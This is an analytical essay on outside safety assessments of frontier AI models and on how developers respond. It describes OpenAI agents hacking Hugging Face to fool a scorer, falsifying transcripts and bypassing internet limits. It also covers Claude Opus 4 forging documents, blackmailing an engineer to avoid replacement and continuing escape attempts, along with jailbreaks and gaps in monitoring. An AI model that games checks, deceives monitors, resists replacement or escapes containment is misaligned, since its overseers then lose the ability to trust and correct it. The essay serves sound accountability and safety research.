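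The investigators also changed the usual explanation of the attack, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. In its technical report, OpenAI described agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the expected answers. But the agents expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer, though OpenAI's version of it made no such check. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its blog post that day, but it had drawn on the investigation, so it is hard to tell who worked this out first.

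The right fix depends on the agent's motive. Hiding the answers better won't stop an agent that already has them and wants to look honest. Such an agent has a reason to falsify the records that monitors rely on, and at least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in doing so. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people.

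OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring on this point than it should be. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts, unless OpenAI meant only that no agent had successfully edited a log afterwards. The investigators also found no successful edits of that kind. They could not resolve the discrepancy, because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking it was outside their scope.

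### Who set the terms

The New York Times article alleged that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where one of the investigators works, said the investigation had covered only a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more informative about how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the causes.

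OpenAI's technical report supports Shlegeris's view. On 19 July agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's computers. In a separate run that day, agents based on another unreleased model regained control of the package service. That model came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its main findings, but METR and Redwood had no chance to examine this part.

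Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, compared AI companies with the nuclear and aviation industries. Those industries also care about their intellectual property, she said, but outsiders can still get access to their systems.

OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their report. It called the collaboration an important precedent and promised to use what it had learned to better support future investigations. The reply does not address the complaint about scope. OpenAI did extend the visits and supply more data on request, and the researchers found its staff forthcoming. It also allowed the terms to be published, so critics could see what the researchers had not examined.

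OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. According to the investigators, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also disclosed that, while drafting the report, they worried it might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. This worry influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions.

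### What changed, and what caused it

OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym evaluations on 19 July and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. The investigators did not arrive until 29 July, so OpenAI took these steps in response to the incident alone.

OpenAI announced a broader slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The evidence about Astra might have led OpenAI to slow down even without the break-in.

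OpenAI also began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at Sol's level or above uses tools. The monitoring system examines agents' actions and written reasoning. When it reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, an expense that is better evidence of a real change than a promise would be.

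OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already used the incident to make at least some of its monitoring better at recognising this behaviour, and a developer can catch an attack it has already studied more easily than a new one.

The investigators may have had more influence on training. They found that impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating and that agents readily took on work from strangers on the message board. OpenAI is now rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken and teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions. But its own researchers were studying the same events and would probably have reached both ideas anyway. As with Anthropic's declaration, the outsiders' effect on public knowledge is clearer than their effect on the company's actions.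 METR's warning from June also applies to the new training, because a model that cheats less in future tests may have improved or may have learned to hide its cheating.

A separate event caused the pause in the autumn. On 20 September an agent in a training run found another way around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also highlighted this failure. Staff were unsure whether to stop the run, and did so by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

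OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case, the argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The company fixed the security flaw and tested its systems further. It reported in November that it had ended the pause on 1 October. It decided not to resume training the model involved.

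The September event was an unplanned test of the August repairs, with mixed results. An alert led OpenAI to stop the agent, whereas in July OpenAI had learned of the break-in a week after the agents lost access to Hugging Face. But the stronger isolation announced in August still had a flaw. If the alert was of the most severe kind, staff also took about two hours longer than OpenAI's new rule allowed. No outsider had published a test of the repairs by then, and METR's review of the monitoring did not come out until October.

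### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

On 28 July, the day before it agreed on terms with OpenAI, METR proposed a standard way to handle such events. Developers would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their intentions, and would investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least thoroughly review them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access these researchers would need, which is much more than the OpenAI investigation allowed.

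| METR's proposal | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with the fullest set only on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | No search, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
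| Judgement on whether the planned remedies address the causes | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

METR had allowed for narrower initial investigations to establish basic facts quickly, and the OpenAI investigation did this well. Six of its seven questions resembled ones in the proposal, and OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the incident. But the investigators could not ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Those answers would matter most to anyone deciding whether it was safe to resume training.

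OpenAI addressed the last of these itself. It reviewed its records and found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had in some cases rewarded agents for probing systems they should not have been using. No outsider has been able to repeat this analysis in public, and nobody can run new experiments on the research model while OpenAI keeps it in restricted storage. Restricting access was a sensible precaution, but OpenAI did not delete the model, so it could still let investigators run it under tight controls.

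METR's inquiry into agent incidents at Anthropic has produced fewer public findings. Anthropic discovered the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 while gathering transcripts for METR, and the detailed account of those incidents still comes from the company itself. Fortune (2026) reported that both developers partly blamed their reinforcement learning environments, and Redwood thought that OpenAI's agents were seeking a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme. METR now recommends that anyone analysing a developer's incidents also ask whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. METR would need to study how Anthropic's models were trained to answer that question there, which it could not do at OpenAI.

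## How developers respond, and who checks the fix

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI added monitoring, changed how it trained its models and paused some of its work. These measures cost it very different amounts, and the cost helps to show how much a finding mattered to the people who received it. The usual responses run roughly from cheap to expensive:

| Response | What the developer gives up | What may stay as it was |
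|---|---|---|
| Dispute the finding | Staff time, perhaps some credibility | Everything |
| Reword the report | A more flattering document | The model and its safeguards |
| Patch | Hours or weeks of engineering | The cause, if the flaw is one of many |
| Retrain | Computing power and time | Behaviour that the new training misses or hides |
| Delay the release | Revenue, and ground against rivals | The fault, if nobody uses the time |
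| Restrict access | Customers, or staff use of the model | The risk from everyone who still has access |
| Stop | The money already spent on the model | The methods that produced it |

A developer's response counts to the extent that it departs from the developer's own plan. A large training run can cost more than a week's delay, and a delay costs nothing if the launch was going to be late anyway.

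### Why the cost matters

Developers that take findings seriously will patch a small flaw, but so will developers that only want to look serious. A patch is therefore weak evidence that a developer is serious. Suppose, with made-up figures, that half of all developers are serious. When a finding calls for a patch, serious developers supply it 95% of the time and the others 90%. When a finding calls for a delay, serious developers delay 50% of the time and the others 5%. Seeing a developer patch a flaw should then raise the estimated chance that it is serious from 50% to about 51%, while seeing it delay a release should raise that chance to about 91%. A developer that refuses to patch is probably not serious, since the chance falls to about 33%.

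An easy fix is often the right one. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found. CAISI first thought they were useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent and produced an attack that worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. Retraining a model or withdrawing a product would be an excessive response to flaws that OpenAI's engineers could fix. OpenAI presents the work as an example of rapid feedback that gets such flaws resolved.

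A more disruptive response is not better in itself. If people judged frameworks by how much disruption they caused, assessors would have a reason to exaggerate and developers would have a reason to stage delays. The response has to fit the cause of the problem. A patch can fully repair a coding error, but it can't repair a model's tendency to deceive. Even in the ChatGPT Agent case, closing the two vulnerabilities would not by itself make the agent harder to hijack. A record of quick patches shows that the developer has good engineers and listens to outsiders, but not how it would respond to a finding that no patch could address.

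### Claude Opus 4: retrained but not retested

In May 2025 Anthropic published such a finding about its own model, Claude Opus 4. It had hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Apollo reported that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In the tests the snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading worms, all to undermine its developers. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed, and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the snapshot schemed so often that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

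Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, includes this advice in full. Anthropic agreed that the rise in deception since its previous model was "highly concerning", and said it had seen much the same in its own tests. It also raised doubts about Apollo's method. In most of the tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". None used an ordinary prompt, and details such as a company called "SocialMedia Co." made the scenarios look artificial.

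Anthropic blamed most of the behaviour, though not all of it, on a known defect. Early versions obeyed almost any instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users arrive. Some would readily plan terrorist attacks if the system prompt asked. Anthropic made several rounds of changes to the training, and restored a relevant dataset that it had left out by accident. It concluded that it had largely solved the problem. (It also released Opus 4 under stricter security rules than earlier models, but that was a precaution about biological and other weapons and had nothing to do with Apollo's advice.)

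When it published, Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the released model. It relied on its own tests of similar scenarios, which led it to believe that the final model's behaviour was "roughly in line with other deployed models". That may well be true, but other results in the same document are more worrying. In one scenario, Opus 4 learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs even when its replacement shared its values, and it did so more often than earlier models. Anthropic had built the scenario so that the only alternative was to accept replacement, and it found such extreme actions rare and hard to provoke otherwise. Still, the results were mixed enough to make Apollo's tests worth rerunning.

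Anthropic also disclosed a fault that it left largely in place. If Opus 4 believed it had already begun to escape from Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Ordinary training had done little to discourage this, and Anthropic added specific countermeasures only very late. Anthropic judged that its security would stop a model with Opus 4's abilities from escaping.

A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" to get such advice from Apollo and not hire it again for the final tests. The commenter still thought the document good overall, and considered companies that admit no risks far worse. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* gives a better reason for a second assessment. A glaring fault can hide subtler ones, because people blame it for every odd result. After Anthropic had repaired the glaring fault, a second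 outside assessment might have found the subtler ones, so it could have been nearly as valuable as the first. The same commentary accepts that the release was quite unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The case is weaker evidence for outside assessment than Apollo's blunt advice suggests. Apollo was warning against a version with a defect Anthropic meant to fix, and training was still under way, so Anthropic could follow the advice about release without giving up a launch. Anthropic had noticed the same behaviour itself and might have made the same repairs without Apollo. In its account of Apollo's work, Anthropic did not explain what it had done about the advice against internal use. Apollo clearly changed the public record by giving readers an outside judgement that was harsher than Anthropic's own.

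### gpt-oss: nine recommendations out of seventeen

Retraining changed Opus 4 itself, while the outside reviewers of gpt-oss were trying to change an experiment that OpenAI used to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with the models. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine of them.

The figure of nine out of 17 is almost meaningless unless we know which nine. Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test about laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. This made ProtocolQA unusually important, because its result could determine whether OpenAI rated a model "High" for biological risk.

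OpenAI listed the adopted and rejected recommendations separately in an appendix to the gpt-oss model card, and says it explained each rejection. It also told METR directly, and METR reviewed the published results. Developers can reject advice in good faith, since reviewers can be wrong or ask for more than an experiment needs. Published reasons let others judge the rejections, and developers could publish their reasons for every assessment with little effort.

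The timing mattered more than usual because OpenAI can patch a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Any mistake in the experiment had to be found before the release. Yet the review put little strain on OpenAI. Improving the experiment took computing power and some weeks of work, while a result that put gpt-oss at "High" would have threatened the release itself. OpenAI did not get that result, so the case shows how it responds to advice about method but not how it would respond to a serious finding.

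### OpenAI's monitoring: patched, by its own account

On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, two outsiders, David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, began a three-week test of the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the system covered, and whether an agent could disable or evade it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes unusually deep access, including the company's code, the monitors' instructions and interviews with about a dozen staff.

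METR found several previously unreported weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. It also estimated that the system could monitor between 75% and 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Monitors can't catch bad behaviour in traffic they don't cover. If they caught 80% of the bad behaviour in the traffic they did cover, they would catch between 60% and 75% of all bad behaviour.

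OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published on 22 October, as Soni and Mehraj reported for Reuters, although the exercise had ended ten weeks earlier. OpenAI's claim also covers only production safeguards, and outsiders who have not read the full report can't tell how many other vulnerabilities there were or what happened to them.

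OpenAI has also widened the system, which now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). This substantial change answers the question about coverage better than a patch would. But Rein and Kaufman examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July and did not evaluate the changes already in progress. It is also unclear how much credit they deserve for the changes. OpenAI says their findings "helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system", which is believable, but the break-in alone would have been reason enough to expand it.

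There is some reason to expect that more weaknesses remain. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar test at Anthropic in March 2026 and also found several new vulnerabilities. Since two small teams have each found new weaknesses in a few weeks, a third might find more even after the known ones are repaired.

### GPT-5.6: a restriction with no published finding

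A month before that test began, OpenAI accepted a restriction that it openly disliked. On 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, it released GPT-5.6, the family of models that includes Sol, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The public got the models on 9 July. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked a company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

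A costly response like this would seem to show a framework working if a test result had prompted it, but the public evidence suggests that none did. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, meaning it was about as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos models, and because they wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for such models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted confirmation that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Officials had previewed the model's capabilities, but neither they nor OpenAI has named a particular fault or test score as the reason. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, mentions only concerns about potential cybersecurity risks.

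After the request, CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios's *Scoop* (2026). Axios's source said that the administration had then approved the launch, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide on their own releases. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary testing and ruled out compulsory licences.

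OpenAI had good reason to treat a voluntary request as more than voluntary. Earlier in June the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* quotes him as saying, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

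The counterfactual effect is easier to see here than in any of the cases above, because OpenAI said publicly that it would have preferred something else. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and that it was complying because this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. The government delayed the launch, probably by about two weeks. But it acted because of the model's general ability, so the case is evidence of what political pressure can do and offers little evidence of what happens when an assessor finds a problem. There is no sign that anyone delayed anything because of METR's finding that Sol often cheated.

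### The one before-and-after measurement

These are all single cases, so we have to guess what the developer would otherwise have done. The evidence from facial analysis is closer to an experiment. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs did worst on women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru told the companies, then published the results with the companies' names.

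Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same photographs through the same companies' products in August 2018, and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The error rates for women with darker skin were as follows:

| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
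| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months, and all improved a great deal. In 2018, each did better than Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, although those two made no errors on men with lighter skin.

The design doesn't establish that being named caused the gap between the two groups. Nobody measured Amazon and Kairos the first time. If Amazon's error rate was 33% in 2017, it had barely changed, and the audit would be a good explanation for why the named companies improved. If it was 60%, Amazon had improved about as much as its rivals without any public embarrassment. The auditors also didn't choose at random which companies to name, and some may already have been working on new versions. IBM ended up much closer to Kairos than to Microsoft,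 so being named was clearly not the only thing that mattered.

The timing and size of the improvements still make it likely that the audit contributed to them, especially since errors fell most for the group the audit had highlighted. I would give this evidence more weight than any company's own statement about its assessors' influence. But it doesn't carry over easily to the most capable AI models. Anyone who could buy the product could repeat the test, the fault was quantified, and fixing it made the product easier to sell. A finding about a model's hidden aims or a company's internal monitoring has none of these advantages.

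### What makes a fix verified

Raji and Buolamwini retested the products, a step missing from the 2025 and 2026 cases. Verifying a fix requires such a retest by someone other than the developer, and a convincing retest has four parts.

The retester should start with the same test that exposed the fault, since a different one might have missed it even before the fix. A few clean runs may not be enough. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so if a patch had done nothing, the chance of ten attempts all failing would be about one in a thousand. Rarer behaviour requires far more runs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute placed Sol in situations where sabotage of safety research had already begun, and Sol actively continued it in about 1% of runs. If retraining left that rate unchanged, there would still be a 90% chance of ten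 clean runs. The retester would need about 300 runs to bring the chance of seeing no sabotage below 5%.

The same test is also the easiest one for a developer to pass, because it knows exactly what to fix. The retester therefore needs a new test for the same kind of fault. The two tests can give very different results, as with GPT-5.6. OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many forbidden requests. The best one it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after further repairs. Four private testing firms spent more than a month looking for others, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before the launch.

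The UK institute then found new universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, and OpenAI worked to block each one. At the public launch, the institute still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Its speed overstates the danger because it had help that real attackers lack, such as the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and live feedback from the filters. OpenAI accepts that any model will probably have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and hard to find. The new tests were discouraging by that standard, although each fix may have worked against the attack it was meant to stop.

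The retest has to cover the final version that customers or staff will use. Apollo tested a snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that no customer received, and Anthropic's belief about the released model is based on its own tests.

| Fix | Same test | Fresh test | Version retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in Claude Opus 4 | No results | Anthropic's own, on similar scenarios | Released model |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Not by the assessors | Not by the assessors | None by the assessors |
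| GPT-5.6 jailbreaks | OpenAI's own | The UK institute found new jailbreaks every time | Successive versions up to launch |
| Gender classifiers | Raji and Buolamwini | None | Products on sale in August 2018 |

Gender classifiers are the only case in which outsiders published a retest that found clear improvement. But the companies knew the test in advance, so they could have tuned their products to photographs of politicians without improving as much on everyone else.

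Finally, any claim that a fix was verified needs a date, because developers keep changing their models and the systems around them. OpenAI was rebuilding its monitoring while Rein and Kaufman were still testing it. Repairs can also be lost by accident. Anthropic repaired Opus 4 partly by adding a dataset it had forgotten to include in training, and a developer could make the same mistake with its next model.

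## Independence, access and the right to publish bad news

Rein and Kaufman agreed to terms under which the public got only a broad summary of their report on OpenAI's monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they worked with an escort, on OpenAI computers that never left the premises. Unlike the assessors in some earlier evaluations, they had no independent right to disclose OpenAI's redactions, so readers of the summary can't tell whether anything is missing.

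The terms of an engagement affect both what the assessor can find and what it can publish. Limits on access are harder to notice than limits on publication, because nobody has to suppress a finding the assessor could never have made. For example, an assessor with no access to staff messages could honestly report finding no early warning of the Hugging Face break-in, even though some of OpenAI's staff had seen agents reaching the internet in May.

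### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators.

Anthropic set four conditions for evaluators of the most capable models. Evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how a test can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They should be independent, with no shares in the developer and no financial or operational dependence on it. They need access to the model's training and safeguards as well as the model itself. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they must also be free to publish what they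 observe without prior restrictions.

Not all of Anthropic's partners meet these conditions. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Assessors in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Assessors in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. The top tier, which only METR has reached, adds employee-like access.

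An assessor who needs approval is not free to publish, so the lowest tier fails Anthropic's fourth condition. Some details about biological weapons should certainly not be published, but a right to redact them would keep them out of the report without giving Anthropic control of the whole report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

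Accenture's independence is open to doubt. It promotes Anthropic's products, which gives it a conflict of interest, and according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. But Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, so it may well meet the condition as written.

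METR's terms are the most generous. Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, architecture is excluded because METR may also work for rival companies, but Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the need is strong enough. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

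The team is also isolated from the rest of METR. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for the six team members to get a second opinion from colleagues.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected to the size of the team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that the six would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. In security audits, he said,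 two people find real problems in the areas they have time to reach. Krell still preferred the arrangement to none. Given his objection, a favourable report from this team should state which areas it examined. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and other limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

### OpenAI's first phase

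OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026 and gave each a defined task. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the terms.

Six people from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims are specific enough to be proved false, since a single confirmed attempt, for example, would refute the claim about internal use.

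METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and will see saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader assessment. Choosing the largest run is better than choosing a convenient one, but problems can arise elsewhere. An assessment of one run would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack unless that run had produced it. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another assessment of the monitoring system, but not on its scope.

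Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if it found that the tests had missed something serious in such a model, the public would not learn of it from Transluce. The two parties also intend to hold an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

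Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which is some evidence of independence. But a company that helps build a safeguard is poorly placed to judge it.

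The two arrangements compare as follows:

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | A separate task for each assessor |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Staff interviews | Staff may talk as they would to a colleague, outside fixed categories | Apollo may talk to pre-approved staff, and to others through OpenAI |
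| Choice of assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which often approves individual team members too |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions |
| Delay | No such right reported | OpenAI may request one |
| Veto | None | No general veto, but Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |
| Describing redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

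The right to request a delay comes from OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). A short delay can give engineers time to close a security hole before attackers read about it, but a delay that lasts past a release would keep the finding from influencing public debate about that release.

Apollo's terms have two unusual safeguards. OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess. But OpenAI can withhold information on the grounds that sharing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or expose intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Those grounds are reasonable, but broad enough that OpenAI could use them to withhold a lot of unfavourable evidence.

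### Altman's promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar commitment the same day. Reuters later reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

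Critics said OpenAI's terms fell well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

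The approved list is a weakness because managers can only recommend people they know to be relevant, and an assessor most needs to hear about problems that managers have not recognised. If the leaders who handled OpenAI's July outage had drawn up such a list, they could easily have left out the team that noticed the agents' message board in May, without meaning to hide anything.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also stops Apollo from publishing accurate information if OpenAI won't attest to it and the confirming evidence is in a system Apollo can't see. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to attest, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

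thezvi's main objection is that none of the four tasks includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could have confirmed everything in its scope in July while the monitors still didn't cover the hacking evaluations. Yet thezvi also welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had picked good assessors. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, called METR's part extremely narrow but considered the collaborations reasonable as a first step.

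OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most.

OpenAI is right that there is no settled standard. Anthropic said the same in September, and added that there was no settled system of funding either. But the lack of a standard does not explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised. By November it could have used Anthropic's terms as a model, or METR's proposal of 14 October that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication. OpenAI's terms improve on those of its July pilot, but employees do not normally need permission to talk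 to most colleagues, so the terms do not amount to employee-like access in any ordinary sense. Transluce's next assessment will be an early check on the promise to go deeper.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, six weeks before it announced the programme. On 1 October it said an investigation had confirmed that three people "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to an AFP report in The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Some of the alleged violations concerned work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

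The researchers gave a different account on 8 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told Korbak it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

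Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared the dismissals had discouraged former colleagues from speaking freely.

OpenAI disputed this the next day. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but about a breach of trust and of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI did not say what the researchers had shared.

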